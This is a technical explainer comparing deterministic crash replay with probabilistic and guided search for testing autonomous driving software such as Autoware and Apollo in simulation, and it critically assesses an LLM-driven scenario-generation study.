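# Probabilistic search-based testing and deterministic replay for finding failures in autonomous driving software

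## What are the two ways of testing, and what counts as a failure?

An automated driving system (ADS) is software that performs the whole task of driving, for some or all of a journey, without human supervision. Developers test it on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. Road driving alone is a slow way to learn about safety because dangerous situations are rare. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that an ADS would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is 20 per cent safer than the average human driver. Testers therefore create dangerous situations on purpose, mostly in simulation, and real crashes are a natural source. A tester can rebuild a crash once, as exactly as possible, and run the software through it, or turn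 the crash into a family of similar situations and run the software through many of them.

Crash 128697 in a database of the US road safety agency, NHTSA, happened in daylight on a dry two-lane road. The driver of an eastbound Chevrolet Monte Carlo reportedly fell asleep, and the car drifted left over the centre line and hit a westbound Volkswagen New Beetle head-on. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) uses this report and others like it to test Autoware, an open-source ADS. For illustration, we assume that the software drives the Volkswagen, which makes it the ego vehicle, the field's name for the vehicle the tested software controls.

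In deterministic replay, the tester reconstructs the crash by giving every quantity a single value, such as the speed of each car, the distance between them when the drift begins, the angle of the drift, and the weather. The crash narrative includes only some of these values and omits both cars' speeds, so even a faithful reconstruction contains guesses. The simulator then runs that one reconstruction, and the tester expects the same result each time.

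To vary the crash, the tester gives each uncertain quantity a range. For example, each car might travel at 8 to 12 m/s, and the drift might begin when they are 40 to 80 metres apart. If neither car brakes, they meet after between just under two seconds and five seconds. In every version a car comes head-on over the centre line, but the software has very different amounts of time to react. Safa and colleagues claim that varying a crash-derived scenario exposes failures that a single replay misses, including failures in vehicle control. Judging that claim requires knowing how the software is built and what a simulator repeats in a replay.

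### From sensors to pedals

Many ADSs are modular, with each program passing its results to the next. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* lists seven parts, which are sensing, map, localisation, perception, planning, control and vehicle interface. In the example of the drifting Chevrolet, sensing collects and cleans data from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Localisation works out where the ego vehicle is on the map. Perception detects the Chevrolet as an object, tracks it from one moment to the next and predicts where it will go (some designs make prediction a separate module). Planning combines the route, the map and the predicted movements into a trajectory, a path with a speed attached to each point. Here the trajectory might have the ego vehicle brake hard and move towards the right-hand edge of the road.

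Control makes the vehicle follow that trajectory. Autoware's *Control component design* divides the work between a lateral controller, which computes the steering, and a longitudinal controller, which computes speed and acceleration. A gate then selects one source of commands, since an external operator or an emergency manoeuvre can take precedence, and limits abnormal values such as a sudden steering change. The command still specifies a target tyre angle, speed and acceleration rather than pedal positions, so an adapter uses lookup tables to find the accelerator or brake value for each combination of speed and acceleration. Autoware's *Vehicle interface* also specifies that the vehicle reports back its actual speed and steering angle. In an older version of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the control module itself issues the throttle, brake and steering commands.

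A control-level failure belongs to this last stretch of the chain. The planned path was acceptable, but the vehicle did not follow it.

Tests of single modules are easier to scale up than tests of the whole chain, but they miss the interactions among modules, as Zhong and colleagues point out. The chain is also changing, since Autoware 2.0 adds AI planning alongside the rule-based modules, although the rule-based chain remains the default, according to Autoware's *Architecture design*.

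### Closing the loop

In a closed-loop simulation, the software's commands move the ego vehicle and so change what its sensors receive next. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a testbed built from real driving recordings, runs this loop in steps. The simulator holds the current state of the scene, including the positions of the ego vehicle and all other road users. From that state it renders the camera images and lidar sweep that the ego vehicle would receive. The software under test uses these to plan a trajectory, the ego vehicle moves along it, and the other road users respond to its new position. This produces the state for the next step. If the ego vehicle brakes late in one step, the car ahead is closer in the next, so small errors can build up into a crash.

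An open-loop test lacks this feedback. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes both modes for nuPlan, a benchmark for planning software. In open-loop mode, the ego vehicle follows a human driver's recorded path whatever the planner proposes, and the score measures how close the proposals come to that path. A planner that would have driven into the Chevrolet gets a poor score, but no collision happens in the test.

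A closed-loop test may run only part of the ADS. In nuPlan's closed-loop mode, the planner outputs a trajectory, and the benchmark's own controller and a simplified model of vehicle motion carry it out. The testbed of Li and colleagues also uses its own tracker to execute the plan. Such set-ups can reveal bad plans but not control-level failures of the ADS, because they don't run its control module.

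The simulator's timing settings also matter for flaky scenarios, which pass in some runs and fail in others with nothing changed. Simulators advance in time steps. Safa and colleagues use the open-source simulator CARLA, whose documentation page *Synchrony and time-step* distinguishes a synchronous mode, in which the connected program controls the simulation, from an asynchronous one.

### One set of numbers or a range of them

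*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced the terms that most of the field now uses for test situations. It defines three kinds of scenario because safety experts want to discuss scenarios in ordinary language, while a test bench requires exact values. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "a car crosses the centre line into oncoming traffic". A logical scenario describes the same situation through parameters with ranges, and may add probability distributions or conditions that link the parameters. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value.

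*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) defines a logical scenario mathematically as a function from a parameter space *X*, a region of *n*-dimensional space, to concrete scenarios. For the Chevrolet crash, a point in *X* could be *x* = (*v*₁, *v*₂, *d*, *θ*), where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the two cars, *d* is the distance at which the drift begins and *θ* is its angle. Each point gives one variant of the crash. A deterministic replay tests a single point, while ten values for each of the four parameters give 10,000 points.

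The same paper distinguishes two meanings of "concrete scenario". Before a run, a concrete scenario fixes only the starting scene, not the models that govern how the participants behave. After the run, it is the full sequence of what happened. The starting scene determines that sequence only if the tester has also fixed the models and they are deterministic. "Running the same scenario again" can therefore mean repeating the starting conditions or repeating the movements, which are different tests.

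Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, assume that a logical scenario can never fully reflect the functional scenario it came from, because nobody can list every relevant parameter. Any parameter left off the list stays constant throughout the campaign. If road friction is left out, for example, all 10,000 variants take place on the same dry road.

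### Verdicts and distances

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario together with pass/fail criteria. The rule that applies the criteria is called the oracle. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the oracle returns a separate verdict for each property under test, which can be a safety requirement, a performance requirement or a traffic rule. The same run can therefore pass on one property and fail on another. For example, an ego vehicle that avoids the Chevrolet by swerving across a solid line satisfies a no-collision rule but breaks a lane rule.

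The tester partly chooses what counts as a failure, and that choice can reverse a result. Li and colleagues count a collision as the ego vehicle's fault unless the ego vehicle is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind. A Volkswagen that brakes to a standstill before the Chevrolet hits it has not failed under that rule, but it has failed under a rule that counts every collision. Neither verdict identifies a defect in the software. A collision rule also cannot distinguish a bad plan from a good plan badly executed, so to call a failure control-level, the tester also has to compare the planned trajectory with the one the vehicle drove.

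An oracle only classifies a run as a pass or a fail, which is too coarse to guide a search. If the cars miss each other by 30 centimetres in one run and by three metres in another, both runs pass, but the first is clearly the better place to look for a crash. Fitness is a number that captures this difference. *SimFusion* (2026), a tool for testing ADSs, gives the minimum distance between the ego vehicle and other traffic as an example.

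Once the oracle and fitness are defined, there are two broad ways to choose variants, which Zhang and colleagues call naive and guided search. Naive search, or sampling, draws variants from the parameter ranges without using the results of earlier runs. If the sampling distribution resembles real traffic, the share of failing runs also gives some indication of how often such failures would occur.

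A guided search uses earlier results to choose the next variants. *SimFusion* starts with a sampled set of scenarios, runs them, and records the fitness and verdict of each. It then selects scenarios for the next generation, and its generator alters them to produce new ones. It repeats this process until the testing budget runs out, then returns every scenario that violated the oracle. *Drivora* (2026), an infrastructure for this type of testing, keeps the same parts separate so that a tester can replace any of them, and it runs several simulations in parallel.

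How well a guided search finds failures depends on its fitness function. A search that minimises distance to other cars, for example, is not steered towards cases where the ego vehicle runs a red light at an empty junction. And because the search favours near-misses, the share of its runs that fail does not estimate how often failures happen on the road. Safa and colleagues use the term "probabilistic search-based testing", which combines sampling and guided search, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

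### Three procedures that share the name "replay"

So far, "replay" has meant a scripted re-enactment in which the software drives the ego vehicle. Engineers also use the word for two other kinds of test, and the three exercise different parts of an ADS. In one, the other road users repeat logged movements. In the other, recorded messages go straight into one or more modules.

| Procedure | What the modules receive | Does the ego vehicle's driving affect later input? | Modules exercised |
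|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted re-enactment | Simulated sensor data | Yes | All |
| Scripted re-enactment | A simulated list of objects | Yes | Planning and control |
| Logged traffic | Simulated sensor data | Yes | Perception to planning; control only if the ADS's own controller is in the loop |
| Logged traffic | A recorded list of objects | Yes | Planning, and control under the same condition |
| Recorded messages | Recorded sensor data or module outputs | No | Those that receive the messages, usually sensing, localisation and perception |

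In a scripted re-enactment, the Chevrolet drifts over the line at a set moment and the ADS has to respond. How much of the software this tests depends on what the simulator supplies. Autoware's *Quick start demos* include one simulator that imitates the sensors, which tests every component, and a lighter one that places boxes where objects should be, which leaves out perception. Safa and colleagues run Autoware in closed loop in CARLA and compare testing many variants with replaying one fixed reconstruction.

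Logged traffic has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't react to the ego vehicle. Karnchanachari and colleagues call road users that follow their recorded tracks "non-reactive log-replay agents". If the ADS brakes earlier than the recorded human driver did, a car recorded behind that driver keeps to its track and hits the ego vehicle from behind. Zhong and colleagues note that simulations based on recorded data quickly become unrealistic once the ego vehicle leaves its original path. One remedy, available in nuPlan, is to let the other vehicles brake according to a car-following model, though nuPlan's pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording. In the Chevrolet crash, non-reactive replay is realistic for the car whose driver was asleep, but not for the traffic around it.

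Testers accept this weakness because recorded movements are realistic and repeatable. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines them with simulated sensor data for the ego vehicle. *Evaluate Perception Reproducer*, a tool from the Autoware developer TIER IV, feeds recorded objects to Autoware's planning and control modules, choosing them based on the ego vehicle's current position.

Message replay runs the software on recorded input without driving a vehicle. TIER IV offers a second tool that does this with Autoware in open loop, to check sensing, localisation and perception and to catch regressions, meaning changes that make a new version worse than the old one. Autoware's *An example procedure for adding and evaluating a new node* explains how to test a new localisation program this way and how to switch planning and control off. The recording limits what can be tested. For example, the sample in Autoware's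 *Rosbag replay simulation* omits camera images for privacy, so it cannot test whether the software recognises traffic lights. A developer could also feed a recorded trajectory to the control module, but the module's commands would not reach a vehicle, so the test could not show whether the car would have stayed on the path.

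## How does one crash report become thousands of test runs?

Safa and colleagues automate the scripted re-enactment of crashes. A language model condenses the written summary of a crash and a sketch of the scene into a short structured description. A template turns that description into a program that generates as many variants of the crash as the tester wants. CARLA then simulates the variants with Autoware driving the ego vehicle, while a monitor records collisions and broken traffic rules.

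### What the crash record contains

The crashes come from the Crash Injury Research and Engineering Network (CIREN), the NHTSA database that includes case 128697. Safa and colleagues sampled 100 of its 2,538 cases. NHTSA runs CIREN to study injuries rather than driving. Teams at trauma centres enrol crash victims who agree to take part, investigators document the crash, and engineers and doctors together work out what caused each injury. According to NHTSA's *Crash Injury Research*, a case has more than 1,000 data points on the crash environment, vehicle damage and the victim's treatment.

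NHTSA's *Crash Injury Research and Engineering Network (CIREN) Data Collection* (2024) describes the database as a purposive sample that is not statistically representative of crashes. Staff select cases for what they can teach about injuries instead of drawing them at random. The database also contains no near misses. The share of variants that fail therefore does not measure how often the software would fail in ordinary traffic.

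To protect patients, NHTSA also removes geographic details from the public files, so a tester cannot look up the road on which the Chevrolet hit the Volkswagen. The online case viewer still lets users filter crashes by the change in a vehicle's speed on impact, which helps to narrow down how fast the cars were going. The pipeline does not use this information, because the language model receives only the sketch, the summary and the relevant traffic rules.

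### From a report to a filled-in form

Safa and colleagues have a language model translate the crash report into a small formal language instead of writing the simulation program directly. They do this because models often produce code with syntax errors or add details that the report does not contain. The language, called the Extended Scenic DSL (domain-specific language, meaning one built for a single kind of task), has four parts, for the environment, the road network, the actors and the oracle. Its grammar lists the usual entries for each part. Weather, for example, can be sunny, rainy, foggy or "not mentioned". An actor has a type, a behaviour such as "go forward" or "turn left", and a position relative to something else, such as in front of the ego vehicle and facing the opposite way.

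The main details of case 128697 change as follows on their way to the simulator:

| Detail | Crash report | Form | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Daylight | "Daytime" | 12:00 |
| Road | Two lanes | Road type, markings, number of ways and lanes | A stock CARLA map (Town02 for a straight two-lane road) |
| Positions | Cars travelling in opposite directions | Relative position and direction | Starting gap of 15 to 20 m |
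| Speeds | Not given | No entry | 8 to 12 m/s |
| Rule broken | Chevrolet crossed the centre line | A section of the California Vehicle Code, with a description | A check by the monitor |

The form has no entry for a vehicle's speed or for a distance in metres, so those numbers come from the template in the next step. The ranges therefore do not reflect what an investigator would consider likely for this particular crash.

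GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, fills in the form. Its prompt contains the grammar, a list of allowed entries, a worked example and an instruction to leave out all trajectories. The model then gets a further prompt to compare its draft with the sketch, the summary and the traffic rules, and to correct any mismatch, such as a wrong number of lanes. Because the model is checking its own work, it may fail to notice something it misread the first time. Safa and colleagues report accuracy only for the finished descriptions, so it is unclear how much the check contributes.

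To measure that accuracy, they compared the model's descriptions of 50 cases with hand-written ones. The environment and road entries were right in 100 per cent of comparisons, the oracle entries in 98 per cent and the actor entries in 97 per cent (the abstract swaps the last two figures). The remaining errors came mostly from legal language that is hard to formalise and from ambiguous arrows in the sketches. These results are good, but the categories are broad. A description can correctly record a car in front, facing the opposite way, without recording whether the crash happened at 30 or 90 km/h. Safa and colleagues also argue that a hand-written reference is reliable only if its writers agree with one another. They claim high agreement but give no figure.

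Other groups convert reports in different ways. *ScenicNL*, an earlier system, has a language model write the simulation program and uses compiler error messages to correct it. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a simpler prompt with a few examples. The model writes each program in about 30 seconds, and most programs need only minor corrections by a person. *LeGEND* (2024) takes two steps, as Safa and colleagues do. One language model lists the vehicles' initial states and interactions in order, another converts the list into a logical scenario, and a conventional search then looks for critical cases. Several methods now read crash reports well enough that the harder questions concern the numbers the reports omit.

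### Where fixed values become ranges

The pipeline writes its simulation programs in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language. An ordinary program places a car at one spot, whereas a Scenic program can give a range of spots and pick a different one each time. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, give this example:

`Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))`

It places a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera and up to 10 metres to either side, with every value in each range equally likely. Anything the programmer leaves out takes a default value. A car with no stated position, for instance, goes to a random point on the road and faces the direction of traffic there. The programmer can also impose conditions that every generated scene must meet.

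A Scenic program thus defines a probability distribution over scenes, which are arrangements of objects and road users (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). In Menzel and colleagues' terms, it is a logical scenario with probabilities attached. Fremont and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from one exact example, through the same example with random noise, to a scenario as general as "a car on the road". They recommend starting from a known failure of the system under test and generalizing it by keeping some features fixed and varying others. Safa and colleagues do something similar, but they start from a crash report, which records the failure of a human driver. The Chevrolet's driver fell asleep, which is no evidence that Autoware would have difficulty on the same road.

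The template contains the actual numbers. It has versions for straight roads, curves, intersections and T-intersections, and a converter copies the entries from the form into the matching version, using default values where the report gives none. At this step, a fixed speed of 10 m/s becomes a range of 8 to 12 m/s, and the starting gap becomes a range of 15 to 20 metres. Safa and colleagues also list environmental conditions among the things they vary, but the mapping they describe is fixed. "Daytime" always becomes 12:00, "nighttime" always becomes 22:00, and each combination of weather and time maps to one of CARLA's presets, such as cloudy noon.

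The choice of range affects how much a crash tells us about the software. If the starting gap separates the two oncoming cars in case 128697 and both start at full speed, they approach each other at 16 to 24 m/s and meet after 0.6 to 1.25 seconds unless one brakes or swerves. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs about 1.25 seconds to stop even under hard braking at 8 m/s², and a stationary Volkswagen would still be in the Chevrolet's way. In most of these variants, the software could avoid a collision only by steering, if at all, and a crash that no driver could avoid is weak evidence against the software.

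The speeds are also low, at 8 to 12 m/s (29 to 43 km/h), which is normal for a town. If the Chevrolet was travelling at 80 km/h, none of the 2,000 variants includes the actual crash. A wider range would include it, but would require more runs or give thinner coverage. CIREN's speed-change data, where a case has them, would be a better basis for choosing the range than one default for every crash.

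Scenic programs can draw their values at random or get them from VerifAI, a separate toolkit that can search for failures. According to Scenic's documentation, VerifAI spreads values evenly over the range by default and guides the search only if the tester selects another sampler and gives it a score after each run. Safa and colleagues call their method "probabilistic search-based testing", but their results are evidence about sampling, because they report random variants and no such scores, and they leave better parameter search to future work.

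### Running the variants

Autoware and CARLA are separate programs connected by a bridge, software that passes simulated sensor data to Autoware and returns its driving commands to the simulator. Safa and colleagues used one bridge with CARLA 0.9.15 and another, built on the communication software Zenoh, with CARLA 0.9.13. In the Zenoh set-up, two copies of Autoware represent two independent vehicles. Autoware's own control module steers and brakes in both set-ups, so these tests, unlike nuPlan's closed-loop mode, could in principle reveal control-level failures. However, a bridge that delays or mistranslates a command can also push a car off its planned path. Safa and colleagues do not report results separately for each bridge, so readers cannot tell whether a given failure occurred with both.

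During each run, the monitor checks the vehicles against 11 rules based on the California Vehicle Code. It measures behaviour including stopping, speed, lane keeping and the distance to the car ahead, and classifies bad outcomes as rule violations or collisions. California law is an odd standard for these crashes, because all five hospital systems that now enrol CIREN patients are in the eastern half of the United States, although San Diego County took part until 2010. The choice of state probably makes little difference for basic rules such as stopping at a red light.

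A more serious problem is that it is unclear whose violation the monitor records, because Safa and colleagues do not state which car Autoware drives in case 128697. If it drives the Volkswagen, the car that crosses the centre line is the scripted Chevrolet, and a recorded violation shows only that the script ran as written. If it drives the Chevrolet, the software has to cross the line for some reason other than sleep. The cause might be a defect, which would be an important finding, or the scenario might force the crossing. A count of one violation is consistent with all three cases.

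### What the study measured

Safa and colleagues generated 2,000 random variants per scenario and selected 20 samples. Two assessors compared the simulated scenes with the original crashes and rated each as a match, mostly a match, partially a match or no match. For two of the six scenarios, more than 80 per cent of the ratings were full matches. For the T-intersection, nearly 90 per cent were a match or mostly a match. These ratings show that a person recognises the crash in the simulation, but they are weak evidence that speeds or timing are accurate, because the crash report often omits them. The study also does not explain how the 20 samples were chosen to be representative.

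The assessors also counted the traffic rules broken in each scenario, and Safa and colleagues compared their counts with the monitor's:

| Who counted | Straight 1 | Straight 2 | Intersection 1 | Intersection 2 | T-intersection | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Assessor 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Assessor 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each number is a count of violations in a scenario, between one and three, not a count of failing runs out of 2,000. The study reports that the variants "consistently" triggered the intended violations, such as crossing into the opposite lane or running a red light, but gives no failure rates. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a violation occurred in all 2,000 variants or in 1,500 of them, or which speeds and gaps made it more likely.

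The table is good evidence that the monitor works, since the monitor's results match the first assessor's in all six scenarios and the second's in four.

### The claim about control-level failures

The claim about vehicle control appears only in the study's discussion section, where Safa and colleagues mention failures that the human reviewers had not explicitly anticipated, including "involuntary violations caused by control-level failure conditions". They call finding such failures the main benefit of moving from a single reconstruction to many variants. They do not report how many occurred, describe an example, or trace any to a part of Autoware.

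The table gives little support to the claim that the variants exposed violations the assessors did not expect. If the variants had done so, the monitor's count should be higher than the assessors' counts. It is higher than the second assessor's in two scenarios, by one violation each time, and in both it equals the first assessor's. Additional failures may have occurred in runs that the table leaves out, but the study contains no data on them.

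The consistent results also weaken the claim. If nearly every variant of a crash leads to the same violation, a single replay would have revealed that violation too. Variation is useful when outcomes differ, for example when the software handles the scenario at 9 m/s but fails at 11 m/s. Consistent results do show that the failure doesn't depend on one exact set of numbers, but that is a different benefit from finding new failures.

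The T-intersection scenario suggests another explanation. In the original crash, a vehicle's brakes failed and it entered the junction without stopping. The simulation followed the crash report by forcing the vehicle into the junction, which reproduced the collision. The phrase "involuntary violations caused by control-level failure conditions" fits a car that cannot brake. If that is the intended meaning, the failure came from the crash report, not from Autoware, and the variants did not discover it. Safa and colleagues do not say which meaning they intend.

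The monitor could not have settled the matter by itself either, because it checks what a vehicle did, not what the software had planned. Tracing failures to their causes is feasible with Autoware. *Txt2Sce* (2025) generated 4,373 scenario files from textual reports, ran Autoware on them, and examined its source code together with the unexpected behaviour and the conditions that triggered it. This examination revealed specific defects in Autoware's code and design.

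The claim may still be true. Autoware's controller was part of the loop, and small changes in speed or timing would plausibly expose its weaknesses. But the study lacks the evidence to distinguish such weaknesses from scripted faults or problems with the bridge.

### Aiming for one faithful reconstruction

The study also does not compare the variants with fixed replays. Other researchers' work on fixed replays shows what a serious reconstruction requires.

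*AC3R* (Huynh, Gambi and Fraser, 2019) presented an early tool for recreating crashes from police reports. According to its code page, *AC3R Demo*, the tool takes semi-structured reports as input and runs the simulations in BeamNG. *Automatically Reconstructing Car Crashes from Police Reports for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (2019) reports that the method produced accurate simulations within minutes, and participants in a large user study also judged them accurate. Later, Safa and colleagues noted that the tool struggles with long reports and realistic scenes, and Salsabil and Elbaum (2026), in *TRACE*, objected that it uses abstract road shapes and concentrates on the impact.

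Salsabil and Elbaum rebuild the road where the crash happened. They use a different NHTSA database, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, whose records include coordinates as well as vehicle speeds and points of impact. Their pipeline downloads the road network around the crash site from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and converts it to CARLA's format. It then alters the converted map, because CARLA does not let vehicles cross solid lines or drive against traffic on some stretches of road. Without that change, a head-on crash like the Chevrolet's could not happen in the simulator.

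The starting positions still have to be estimated, which a language model does by working backwards from the reported speeds, angles and sequence of events. If an estimate puts a car off the road or facing the wrong way, the pipeline returns the error to the model and requests another. A separate program then drives both cars to the crash location and compares the simulated crash with the record. The simulation passes only if the collision happens within 5 metres of the reported location, each car's point of impact is within two clock positions of the reported one (12 is the front of the car and 6 the rear), and each car turned or went straight as reported.

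Of 100 randomly sampled reports, 52 passed all the checks. The pipeline rejected 35 while building the maps, 17 of them because it cannot handle bridges, tunnels and other changes in height, and 13 failed to produce a collision. Salsabil and Elbaum compare each simulated crash with measurements of the real one, which is a stricter test than asking people whether a scene looks right. The two approaches are not directly comparable, though, because CIREN's public files lack the locations that their method needs. Other testers can use the 52 scenarios, but the paper gives no results for any driving software.

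Even these reconstructions are not unique. A tolerance of two clock positions is 60 degrees, so a head-on impact can land anywhere across the front of the car and still pass, and many combinations of speed and starting position would produce such an impact. Instead of using a default range of 8 to 12 m/s, a tester could use these tolerances to help set the range, varying speeds and positions within whatever limits still reproduce the recorded crash when the cars follow their original paths. The driving software would then take over one of the cars.

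### What a fair comparison would measure

To find out whether varying a crash reveals more than replaying it, a tester would need to run both on the same crashes, with the same simulator, bridge and oracle. For case 128697, the fixed version could have both cars travelling at 10 m/s, 17.5 metres apart, with each value in the middle of its range. A poorly reconstructed replay would make the variants look better than they are.

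The number of runs has to match as well. Suppose timing differences inside the simulator make the software fail in one out of every 500 runs of the fixed version. A single replay would almost certainly miss this failure, but the chance of seeing it at least once in 2,000 replays is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. If a tester compared one replay with 2,000 variants, variation would get credit for a discovery that repetition alone could have made. The comparison therefore needs 2,000 runs of the fixed version alongside the 2,000 variants, with a guided search as a possible third method.

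The number of failing runs is a poor measure of success, because 500 of them may have the same cause. It is more useful to count the distinct faults each method finds and the runs it needs to find them. To support a claim about unexpected failures, the reviewers would have to write down the violations they expect before the runs begin. The tester would also need to state which car Autoware drives and exclude violations by scripted cars.

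To find control-level failures, the tester would record the planned path, the commands sent to the vehicle and the path it drove, and examine any run in which the vehicle strayed from an acceptable plan. Rerunning that variant through the other bridge would help show whether the bridge caused the deviation.

Scenic can help testers investigate a failure further. Fremont and colleagues used it to study a neural network that detects cars in images. They wrote a program to reproduce one image that the network misread, then varied some features of the scene while holding others constant. This led them to a gap in the training data, and filling it improved the network's results on its original test. A tester could do the same with a failing variant of the Chevrolet crash, changing only the speed and then only the gap, to see which makes Autoware leave its planned path.

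## Does a guided search find more than a fixed replay or random variants?

Guided search finds more failures than random sampling in the experiments that compare them, often several times as many for the same effort. Most of these experiments tested Apollo, not Autoware. There is much less evidence on fixed replays, because the studies that build variants from real crashes do not report results for the original reconstruction alone. The advantage of guided search depends largely on how common failures are and whether the tester counts failing runs or different kinds of failure.

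### Sampling without feedback

Suppose a crash has two uncertain quantities, a speed between 8 and 12 m/s and a starting gap between 15 and 20 metres. Random sampling draws each value independently, with every value in the range equally likely. If *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, the speed is 8 + 4*u*, and the gap is 15 + 5*u* with a new *u*. Because earlier draws don't affect later ones, several may fall close together and leave a wide part of the range unsampled.

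Halton sampling spreads the points more evenly by following a fixed sequence. To get the speed for variant number *i*, the sampler writes *i* in base 2, reverses the digits and puts them after a binary point. The numbers 1 to 5 become 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.125 and 0.625, which give speeds of 10, 9, 11, 8.5 and 10.5 m/s. The sampler calculates the gap the same way in base 3, which gives 16.7, 18.3, 15.6, 17.2 and 18.9 metres. Each new point tends to fall in an area that earlier points left empty. It doesn't depend on whether earlier runs ended in a crash.

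VerifAI uses Halton sampling by default for any range written as `VerifaiRange`, according to the documentation in Scenic's source code, while Scenic's ordinary `Range` draws at random. Under either default, the variants that Safa and colleagues ran on Autoware were therefore sampled.

### Letting earlier runs choose the next one

In a guided search, VerifAI gives each run a score. If the rule is that the centres of a car and a pedestrian must stay more than 2.5 metres apart, the score is their smallest distance during the run minus 2.5. A closest approach of 3.5 metres scores +1, and one of 2.2 metres scores −0.3, which is a failure. VerifAI stores passes and failures in separate tables, and its active samplers use the scores to pick the next variant. VerifAI's *Basic Usage* lists cross-entropy and simulated annealing samplers as well as the Halton sampler.

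**Cross-entropy sampling** divides each range into buckets and shifts probability towards the buckets that produce low scores. Scenic's default is five buckets, so each covers 0.8 m/s of the speed range and starts with a probability of 0.2. The method's standard update is

*p*(new) = *α* · *p*(old) + (1 − *α*) · *f*

where *f* is the bucket's share of the lowest-scoring runs, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the probabilities change. If three of the five worst runs came from the fastest bucket, then *f* = 0.6. With *α* = 0.5, that bucket's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the sampler draws from it twice as often. After many rounds, nearly all the draws come from a few buckets. This produces many failures, but the sampler may never return to a part of the range that looked harmless early on.

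The multi-armed bandit sampler corrects for this. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added it to the toolkit. For each parameter, it draws from the bucket with the highest value of

*Q* = *μ* + √((2/*T*) · ln *t*)

where *μ* is the share of runs in that bucket that failed, *T* is how often the sampler has used the bucket, and *t* is the number of runs so far. After 100 runs, a bucket with 50 runs and a 30 per cent failure rate has *Q* = 0.30 + 0.43 = 0.73. A bucket with only five runs and no failures has *Q* = 0 + 1.36, so the sampler tries the neglected bucket next.

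**Genetic algorithms** keep a population of scenarios. They alter some at random (mutation), swap parts between others (crossover), run the results and favour the fittest as parents of the next generation. *AV-FUZZER*, by Li, Li and colleagues, uses this method to vary the manoeuvres of the cars around Apollo. Its fitness measure is the distance a vehicle can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop at a comfortable rate. A car with 15 metres free that needs 12 metres to stop has 3 metres to spare, and the search looks for scenarios that reduce this margin. When it finds a promising near miss, a second routine tries many small changes to that scenario. When the population stops improving, the search restarts from scenarios unlike any it has tried.

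Many genetic algorithms choose parents by "roulette wheel", where a scenario with fitness *F* becomes a parent with probability *F* divided by the sum of all fitness values. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of conflicts in a scenario as its fitness, and defines a conflict as two vehicles approaching the same spot within three seconds of each other. A scenario with six conflicts is therefore three times as likely to become a parent as one with two.

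**Simulated annealing** works on one scenario at a time. The algorithm alters the current scenario, runs the new version and always accepts it if it is at least as dangerous. If it is safer, the algorithm accepts it with probability

*P* = exp(−*Δ*/*T*)

where *Δ* is how much safer the new version is and *T* is a number called the temperature. If the smallest time to collision rises by 0.5 seconds, the algorithm accepts the safer version 61 per cent of the time at *T* = 1 and less than 1 per cent of the time at *T* = 0.1. The temperature falls as the search goes on, so the algorithm wanders early and becomes stricter later. Accepting a safer scenario now and then lets the search leave one cluster of crashes and find another.

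### Zhou's crash-based search on Apollo

*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) is the most direct test of guided search on crash data. Zhou started with 143 crashes between two passenger cars from a Chinese database that has video of every case. Rear-end crashes were the most common type. Zhou used crash reconstruction software and the videos to get the speeds and positions before impact. The video method calculates speed by dividing the distance between two reference points by the time the car takes to pass between them.

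Zhou then built one logical scenario from many crashes. It has clear weather, daylight and a straight, dry road, which were the most common conditions in the database. It also has six lanes, although four-lane roads were more common. The scenario is thus a composite, and no single crash has to match it. Apollo drives the rear car, and four parameters vary:

| Parameter | Range | Step |
|---|---|---|
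| Speed of the rear car (Apollo) | 9 to 16.5 m/s | 0.5 |
| Speed of the car in front | 5.5 to 15.5 m/s | 0.5 |
| Distance between them | 13.5 to 32.5 m | 1 |
| Acceleration of the car in front | −0.05 to −1.85 m/s² | 0.2 |

Counting both ends of every range gives 16 × 21 × 20 × 10 = 67,200 combinations. Zhou reports 60,480, which would fit nine acceleration values instead of ten.

The fitness is the smallest time to collision during the run. Time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a 10-metre gap closing at 5 m/s gives 2 seconds. Zhou classes a value of zero as a crash, up to 0.5 seconds as a near-crash, up to 1 second as high-risk, up to 2 seconds as risk, and anything higher as risk-free.

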